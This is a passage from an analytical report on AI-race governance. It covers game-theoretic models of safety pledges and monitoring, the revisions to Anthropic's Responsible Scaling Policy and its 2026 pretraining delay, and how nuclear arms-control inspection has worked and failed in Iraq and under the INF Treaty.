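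| Chance of disaster | What earns the pair more | What spreads with no enforcer | If the enforcer punishes all risk-taking | If it punishes only broken pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Taking risks | Taking risks | Often too much safety | Taking risks |
| 33% to 78% | Safety | Taking risks | Safety, if the punishment is strong | Safety more often |
| Above 78% | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |

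At full strength, the punishment cuts an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which is slower than a safe developer's. This works when the danger is in the middle range, but nobody knows in advance how dangerous a new technology is. If the danger turns out to be low, the same punishment suppresses risk-taking that would have left developers better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Halving the punishment reduces over-regulation but leaves more unsafe developers in the middle range.

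Pledges reduce the enforcer's need to know how dangerous the race is. Two developers may agree to work safely, and the enforcer punishes a developer only if it signs and then cheats. When the danger is low, developers that openly refuse to sign do best, and nobody stops them. When the danger is in the middle range, refusing brings no advantage, because developers willing to sign work safely only with others who have signed, so a refuser has no cautious rival to exploit. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which willing signers stay safe whatever their rival does, and found similar levels of safety.

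The results were much the same when developers punished each other, which also slowed the punisher. The system worked well when punishment slowed the cheat by 1 and the punisher by only 0.3. When it slowed both by 1, some cheats survived. With a 60% chance of disaster, pledges reduced unsafe behaviour at most strengths of punishment. At 75% and 90%, safe behaviour was dominant with or without pledges.

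The case for leaving non-signers alone assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, which is hard to accept for advanced AI. If a disaster also did outsiders harm worth nine times the prize, then by the same calculation risk-taking would be worthwhile only when the chance of disaster was below 3%, instead of 33%. This would eliminate almost the whole range in which universal punishment does harm.

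Learning by imitation also poorly describes how a handful of frontier developers behave in what may be a single race, since they cannot copy the survivors of earlier races. With more competitors, the range in which safety spreads unaided disappears. The simulated institution always catches cheats, uses no resources of its own to do so, and has no incentive to ignore them.

Real pledges may carry no penalties. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model of three competing companies, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A binding common limit on the share of compute used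 for research extends this to 69 months and cuts the risk to 4%. Requiring each company to devote 25% of its compute to safety, instead of 5%, cuts the risk only to 54%. The 75% is an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences between these risks are more informative than their absolute levels. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

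### Trading discoveries for restraint

A developer that is behind may need a better reason to sign an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes a case in which the leading country, fearing catastrophe, prefers to pause, but its rival sees a chance to overtake and races anyway. The leader could offer the laggard something in return for staying out. In *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Stafford and Trager (2022) propose offering knowledge.

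In the model, two states decide in each period whether to do research. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Discoveries bring immediate benefits, and one will eventually turn out to be transformative AI, although nobody knows which. The state that develops it first benefits in every later period, while the other suffers a continuing loss. Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently.

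Stafford and Trager found that in some cases the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example, research costs 1 a period and has a 40% chance of success, each discovery has a 10% chance of being the transformative one, and whoever loses the race is worse off by 4 a period. The pact then works only with a gap of two discoveries. If the gap is one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more, the leader is confident enough of winning to keep its discoveries to itself. Higher stakes can make a deal easier. If the loser is worse off by 1 instead of 4, no gap works, because the leader has less to fear from a race and no longer thinks it worth sharing.

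Paying the laggard instead of sharing knowledge can fail because the leader keeps pulling ahead. Once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and would return to the race before that point, so the leader has no reason to keep paying until then. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so the deal collapses. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard able to race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Payments work in some cases where sharing knowledge doesn't, but sharing works better when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is probably a long way off.

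The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes and helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. The first US and Soviet drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty aimed only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without these weapons, several of which could have built a bomb within a decade, refused to accept a ban without something in return, so the final text of 1968 promised them help with peaceful uses. The precedent is disputed. Some studies cited by Stafford and Trager find that countries receiving such help are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, though one of these also finds that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

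A pact can hold without perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager modeled a laggard that can do research in secret, and found that the pact can still hold if transformative AI is likely to take a long time or if accidents are likely or severe. They also modeled a leader that can hide its discoveries but has agreed to share one with the laggard at fixed intervals. This can also work, but a leader with a run of bad luck may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

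The harder problem is that the agreement requires the laggard to accept losing. In the example, a leader working alone has a 4% chance of reaching transformative AI in each period, so the loss is on average 25 periods away, and the states care less about distant losses. The chance also stays the same however many discoveries they have made, so neither state sees the finish approaching. A real laggard that saw the leader about to win would have strong reason to resume racing or to attack. Stafford and Trager leave conflict and sabotage to later work. Their model also has only two players, so it does not show what happens if a third state receives no help and keeps racing.

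### Paying a matchmaker

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a third party that companies would pay voluntarily. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm they do to others.

Kapelko starts from a 2025 model by Tan in which companies choose when to release an AI whose value changes at random. Releasing first costs *I*. The release is safe with probability *π*, and if it isn't, both the leader and the follower lose *D*. The follower gets a share *S* of the value and the leader gets the rest. A company breaks even by releasing first when the value reaches

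(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / ((1 − *S*) × *π*)

But it would rather lead than follow as soon as the value reaches

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*) × *π*)

The damage *D* does not appear in the second formula, because a company suffers it whoever releases the AI. If *I* is 10, *S* is 0.2, *π* is 0.5 and *D* is 100, companies start rushing at a value of 33, although they would break even only at 150. Tan calls the range between these two values the Suicide Region, and raising *π* to 0.97 eliminates it.

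The matchmaker would raise *π* by funding safety research. It would find companies that could gain by sharing computing power, data or research results, arrange the deal and charge a fee. Companies would use it if the fee was less than both the gain from the deal and the cost of arranging one themselves. A company that went around the matchmaker would lose access to later deals. If a company makes one deal a year, each worth $100 million to it, and its part of the fee is $10 million, cheating saves it $10 million now and costs it $90 million in every later year. Cheating is profitable only if the company values next year's money at less than a tenth of this year's, perhaps because it expects the race to be over by then.

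Kapelko proves that a steady flow of deals closes the Suicide Region in finite time, as long as not too much of the funded research also makes AI more capable. If too much of it does, safety cannot catch up before companies start rushing to release, however many deals are made. In a stricter version of the calculation, any contribution to capability makes a very large volume of deals counterproductive. The matchmaker would therefore have to screen each grant, using a measure of how closely the work tracks general capability.

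The fee has a more basic problem. Kapelko sets it equal to the extra damage the deals are expected to cause by speeding up AI development. If a deal raised the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, the right fee would be $10 billion. Kapelko assumes that the gains from cooperation will comfortably exceed any reasonable fee, but few deals would be worth making with a fee that large. With a lower fee, the matchmaker would be subsidising the race. The arrangement also doesn't oblige anyone to slow down.

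Having few companies helps, since each has few alternative partners and would soon hear about cheating. The matchmaker's incentives are less reassuring. If its staff depend on fees, they have a reason to approve more deals. Kapelko would let the participating companies vote on the fee, but they have a reason to keep it low. Kapelko relies on public accounts and on votes delegated to experts, but concedes that a company still profiting from deals may stay even after the matchmaker visibly abandons its mandate. Government AI programmes could also ignore the matchmaker.

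### The price of finding a cheat

None of these proposals includes the cost of monitoring in its calculations. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper to Gan's model of competing companies, includes it for two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, that may pause together. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, leaving the other with 0.6. If the monitor discovers the cheating in time, the other country resumes racing and both get 1.0.

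A country that cheats therefore gets 1.0 if it is discovered in time and 3.2 if it isn't. Complying guarantees 2.5, so a 32% chance of timely discovery makes cheating and complying about equally attractive. That requirement is surprisingly low, but 68% of attempts to cheat would still succeed. This detection rate may be adequate if countries respond only to expected payoffs, but far too low if one successful attempt could be catastrophic.

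The requirement also gets harder to meet as the pause goes on. At first, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. But Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months even during the pause, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months. The monitor then has to find cheating faster, which costs more, and after 18.9 months the cost exceeds what either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. An agreement is also ruled out from the start if the follower has as much compute as the leader, which cuts its initial catch-up time to 4.4 months. The dates depend on invented payoffs and costs, but the result suggests that frontier companies may find a pause hard to sustain because, although few, they are often closely matched.

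The threat to resume racing is also not always credible. In Gan's scenario where racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than resume racing in response to cheating, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and rising monitoring costs end the agreement at 10.4 months. Stafford and Trager's pact also relies on a threat to restart a dangerous race, so it could fail in the same way.

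A third party holding a deposit could punish cheating without anyone having to race. Suppose each country in Gan's main example deposits an amount worth 1 on the same scale and loses it if the monitor discovers cheating in time. The chance of discovery needed to deter cheating would then fall from 32% to 22%, and the agreement could last until about month 30 instead of month 18.9.

Gan assumes, however, that the monitor reports truthfully. An agency that would lose its funding if the agreement ended has a reason to conceal breaches. Without the deposit, the countries in the main example can afford at most 0.056 discoveries a month and need 0.032 at the start, so the agreement is worth signing only if the monitor reports at least 57% of the cheating it finds.

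## A pause promise with no outside enforcer

Most of the agreements in these models hold because an outsider punishes cheating or a rival can retaliate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had neither form of enforcement. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, on GovAI's research blog, that it was the first policy of its kind and that 11 other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026. Anthropic has revised the policy at least eight times, and those revisions are the longest record of how a frontier developer treats a promise that only it can enforce.

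### What Anthropic promised

The policy rested on if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2, which applied to its models at the time, and ASL-3 in some detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely blank because it couldn't yet tell what models several generations away would need. If a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

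The promise had a rule and a trigger but no outside monitor, since Anthropic judged for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had also deposited nothing that anyone could take away, so only its reputation was at stake.

The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. After two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) says the policy forced it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and considers the burden reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. This is decent evidence that a company will keep a safety promise when the burden is manageable. A long pause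 would have been a far greater burden, and Anthropic rewrote the policy before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise.

### How the terms changed

The original policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Williams and Freund explain that the second version, of October 2024, widened the clause. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

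A pause promise with an exception for emergencies restrains a company less if the exception is widened to apply whenever a rival seems about to go ahead. The leading American AI companies are usually within a few months of each other, so some rival would nearly always be approaching the same threshold as Anthropic. The only remaining dispute would be over the quality of the rival's safeguards, and Anthropic would judge that itself.

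Anthropic loosened other terms too. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required staff to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Full assessments could wait for six months' worth of improvements instead of three. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help no longer triggered stricter safeguards, only more tests. Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had made its teams put frequent testing ahead of good testing, and that specific methods went out of date.

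In 2023 Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had just released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, without keeping that promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Anthropic later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the policy lacked the "warning sign evaluations" that the original promise had also covered. The company's main list of past policy versions omitted the change, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it.

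Anthropic now states plainly in the changelog that it gave up the commitment in version 2.1, dated March 31, 2025, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It dropped the original promise less than two months before it would have had to keep it. On May 14, shortly before activating ASL-3, it also narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered theft of the weights by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards.

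The timing of these changes looks bad, but they may have been honest corrections, since a company learns most about whether a rule makes sense when it prepares to apply it. Outsiders had no good way to tell, because nobody outside Anthropic had to agree to the changes. The promise lacked any outside control over how Anthropic could get out of it.

### Version 3.0 and its successors

Anthropic removed the pause promise in version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans are fairly modest and include keeping its existing ASL-3 protections and publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that explains the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. The more demanding measures are now recommendations. They include security strong enough to stop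 a hostile state from stealing the weights, and a requirement that a developer whose AI can automate AI research make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if its rivals were careless. As Williams and Freund point out, it now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs, or if it is clearly ahead. An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic would still delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate AI research.

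| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
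| A rival is close and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

In the third row, the prisoner's dilemma, the policy leaves Anthropic free to race. Since April 2026 the policy has included a statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases too, though it could do so without a policy. Anthropic also promises a significant effort, but not necessarily a delay, to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost.

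The second row resembles the pledges in Han and colleagues' simulation, where developers worked safely with others who had signed. But in the simulation, an enforcer caught anyone who signed and cheated. Anthropic would have to judge its rivals' safety itself, and it admits it will often lack the information to do so.

Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, does not restore the pause promise. Its most important change is to the threshold for automated research, which determines whether a model counts as highly capable. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration looks likely. Anthropic clarified in July that a large boost from AI would not be enough if other factors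 slowed the work so much that the overall pace stayed the same.

That leaves a lot to judgement. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the faster development to AI itself. The estimate resembles the threshold but covers a narrower set of abilities and uses a different baseline. In November, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Under version 3.4, even crossing the automated-research threshold would not by itself oblige the company to slow down.

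The policy now provides for some outside scrutiny. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must assess the full text and publish an opinion. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They can embarrass Anthropic, but they cannot stop it from going ahead with a model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, make that decision, though the board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being dangerous anyway. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic can wait until the day a change takes effect to publish it.

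### The argument over dropping the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it at length. Part of the case is the collective action problem. If Anthropic stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Some of the higher safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judges that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to reach it easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

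Another reason was the old policy's trigger, a finding that a model had crossed a high threshold. That finding would have led to very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to make it. The science left plenty of room for doubt. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards anyway in doubtful cases. But because it was uncertain about the risk, it had only a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act.

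A stricter pause promise gives a company more reason to misread its own tests. Suppose a pause would cost the company $5 billion, and outsiders have a one-in-five chance of showing that it wrongly denied crossing the threshold. Denial then pays unless exposure would cost more than $25 billion. If the company promises a pause twice as long, costing $10 billion, denial pays unless exposure would cost more than $50 billion. An outside tester who lost nothing from a pause would not have this incentive to misread the results.

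Critics replied that a promise isn't binding if the company can rewrite it at will. They argued that Anthropic would pause only if its leaders thought a pause was a good idea when the time came, since otherwise they would change the policy. One critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another said that people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but said he had always expected the policy to change a great deal. His main hope had been that such policies would lead to regulation, which no longer looked likely.

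In an earlier piece, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared if-then commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it finds faults. He suggested that critics worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually resolve the open questions.

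Anthropic's power to change its own rules helps it develop better ones, but makes its promise hard for others to rely on. Early rules are bound to contain mistakes, and a company should be able to replace a bad test. If competing companies let an outside party approve changes, they could make such corrections without being able to excuse themselves from the agreement. Anthropic partly accepts this, writing in version 3.4 of its policy that third parties would probably be best placed to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are good enough.

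The loss of reputation does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much. Nine months after dropping the pause promise, the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Investors may even have preferred a company that was free to keep racing.

Williams and Freund, who speak for themselves and not for GovAI, at first took a rather negative view of version 3.0 but then warmed to it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pause promise and pause, which would have meant falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down the extra danger from its own models. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they consider the most honest option. They had never thought a pause very likely.

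Williams and Freund still think the promise was useful. Although Anthropic might not have kept it, the promise made releasing a dangerous model more embarrassing, and an actual pause would have sent governments a strong signal. They think a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing anything like the Risk Reports in return. And they argue that if the real obstacle is collective action, Anthropic should be lobbying harder for regulation.

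Williams and Freund are more positive about the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one of these goals, a February 2026 plan to build an internal system that could find ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The company declared the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and marked the result, which is what Williams and Freund mean when they say it will be grading its own homework. It also had little commercial reason to abandon this goal, so the success is weak evidence about how it would treat a goal that hurt its business.

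### The slowdown of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model without waiting for anyone else to slow down. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the main passage of Amodei's essay. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect the weights from theft. Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

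Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training each new frontier model before using that model in any work on more capable successors. Anthropic may use the model for safety and security research immediately. He describes the wait as an experiment.

Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post likewise asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and that faking one now would lose trust for very little gain. One of them would expect Amodei to cheat only in the last few months before superintelligence. This is the power shift problem again,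 since the announcement may be believable because Anthropic would not yet gain much by breaking it.

Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 26 is better evidence for the delay than the essay. Tech Trenches notes that the filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and listed the decision among the risks to investors. Securities law can punish a company for false statements in such a filing about what it has done or plans to do, so in this respect Anthropic did have an outside enforcer. But the law doesn't oblige Anthropic to keep waiting until its safety work is finished.

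A delay that has already happened is mainly a sunk cost, and it is unclear how much Anthropic lost by this one. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. Some of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. If investors did reward the delay, it is weaker evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices. A stronger example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later said this had probably used up a large part of a lead of several months.

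The effect on the speed of AI development is easier to estimate, at least within a model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI). Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to observe the 60-to-90-day wait in the table.

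| Measure | Delay according to Lifland | Delay to superintelligence according to Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | No estimate |
| A 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| A 60-to-90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

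The six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new model, but researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the waiting periods assume that the rule stays in force throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Lifland also thinks the model behind these figures slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. None of the figures measures how well the pause serves Anthropic's stated main purpose, since six weeks of security work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

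Amodei argued in his first essay that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive would greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time.

The training delay has a clear rule, but outsiders cannot check its dates, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume training. The rule for the 14-day wait is unclear, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and Anthropic decides which kind of research it is doing. The outside evaluators Anthropic has agreed to embed could in principle check both measures. But neither measure includes a penalty or anyone to impose one, so a company that was falling behind could start training early or use its new model before the 14 days are up.

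Amodei (2026) also makes a much larger promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely, but he says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The promise takes effect only if the people who would have to give up the company's business change their minds. thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei expects that he would notice the problem and then stop.

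Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He proposes letting the government block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. This would bring back the if-then commitment of 2023, with the state as its enforcer. Lifland supports giving the government that power, but expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of assessing these risks is still weak. He would prefer to cap the compute that companies may use for AI research, which an inspector could measure without deciding whether a model is safe.

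## How arms-control inspection works and where it failed

Anthropic could rewrite its pause promise because nobody outside the company had to approve the changes. Governments that limit their weapons rarely trust each other that much, so over the past sixty years they have developed a routine for checking promises, using either their own inspectors or an international agency. These checks have caught some violations and missed others, and in several cases governments knew about violations and did little.

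### From declaration to sanction

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, is a convenient example. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Most inspection systems go through some version of these steps:

1. Each country declares what it has and where. Under New START, the two sides exchanged full lists twice a year and notified each other when they moved or scrapped a missile.
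2. Inspectors make a baseline count at the declared sites, so that they can recognise later changes. American and Soviet teams spent two months on this in 1988 for an earlier missile agreement, the INF Treaty.
3. Routine and short-notice visits follow. New START allowed 18 a year, as Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* notes. Inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after they had landed in the country.
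4. Technical monitoring continues between visits. Satellites photograph bases, and cameras and seals show whether anyone has opened a store.
5. If the evidence doesn't match the declaration, the inspectors report a finding.
6. Governments decide whether to refer the finding to a higher body, usually the United Nations Security Council.
7. Governments decide on a sanction, which may be a trade embargo, withdrawal from the agreement or nothing at all.

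At a missile base, the hosts first told the New START inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened its nose. A cover over the warheads hid their design but let the inspectors count them. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the previous treaty had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of launcher, which gave an upper limit instead of a true count.

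The four arrangements below differ mainly in who does the checking and who decides what happens next.

| Agreement | Who checks | Who decides that a country has cheated | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | International inspectors | A board of 35 states | Referral to the Security Council, where five states have a veto |
| INF and New START | The other side's inspectors and satellites | The other side's government | Talks in a joint commission, then withdrawal |
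| Biological Weapons Convention | No standing body | Each member for itself | A complaint to the Security Council, again subject to veto |
| 2015 Iran deal | International inspectors | Any one participating state | Old UN sanctions return after 30 days unless the Council votes to keep them off |

### Nuclear safeguards and the lesson of Iraq

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they aren't using nuclear material to make any. The agency has to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly it must notice the loss. Its unit for the first is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste. For the second, the agency estimates how long a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming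 that everything else is ready. The IAEA glossary gives these values:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | As above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months |
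| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3 to 12 months |

An annual visit would be useless for plutonium oxide, because a country could take it the day after the inspectors left and have weapon parts within three weeks. The agency therefore traditionally aimed to check such material about once a month, used fuel every three months and low-enriched uranium once a year. These intervals are less scientific than they look, since an advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

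Inspectors also have to expect that a country might replace stolen fuel rods with dummies, or borrow material from another plant until the inspectors leave. The safeguards of the 1980s could catch this kind of theft, but Iraq used a different method.

Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). They saw two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq had not declared the rest, and the inspectors had only press rumours about it. A British minister told Parliament that the agency's reports had indicated no significant diversion of the safeguarded material (Hansard, 1991), but Iraq was working on a bomb using other material in other buildings.

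After the war, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything and let the agency inspect any suspected site. Iraq's first declaration denied having any material usable in weapons. Inspectors at Tarmiya, supposedly a transformer factory, noticed that the site had needed a huge supply of electricity. American veterans of the Manhattan Project studied the team's photographs, and the evidence began to suggest a programme to enrich uranium with giant magnets. When inspectors arrived unannounced at a military camp where they expected to find the equipment, guards kept them out. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment.

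With the Council threatening further action, Iraq then admitted to three methods of enrichment and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. The uranium amounted to about 40 significant quantities by the agency's measure. Inspectors could not have noticed that it was missing, because it had never been on their list.

Inspectors had checked that Iraq's declaration was correct but not that it was complete. Closing this gap took six years of negotiation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), and produced the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries have to agree to the protocol separately, and those that accept it report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and give inspectors wider access. The IAEA can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only if the country has accepted the protocol, and even then it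 says it cannot provide absolute assurance.

Iraq's confession also depended on circumstances that inspectors can't normally count on. Iraq had lost a war, other governments supplied intelligence, and sanctions were already in force. The case is strong evidence that checking only declared sites is inadequate, but weaker evidence that better access alone would have exposed the programme.

### Two missile treaties

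The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while inspectors watched. Each country could make 20 short-notice visits a year at first, then 15, and later 10. Each also kept a permanent team outside one of the other's factories. The Americans chose Votkinsk, where the Soviets still made a permitted long-range missile that could have concealed part of a banned one.

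These inspection rights ended in 2001, long after the destruction was finished, but the ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. In 2018 American intelligence officials said they thought Russia had hidden the violation by testing the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some other kinds of missile, and over short distances from a mobile one. Together the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

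Russia said that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres and, in January 2019, showed its launch canister to journalists and foreign officers. The United States replied that viewing a stationary missile could not establish its range. Russia also claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. Nobody had the right to carry out inspections to settle either question, and even the old inspections had not been designed to measure a new missile's range. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, five years after making its accusation public. Because a two-country treaty has no judge, withdrawal was the main penalty available to the United States, but it also freed Russia to deploy the missile openly.

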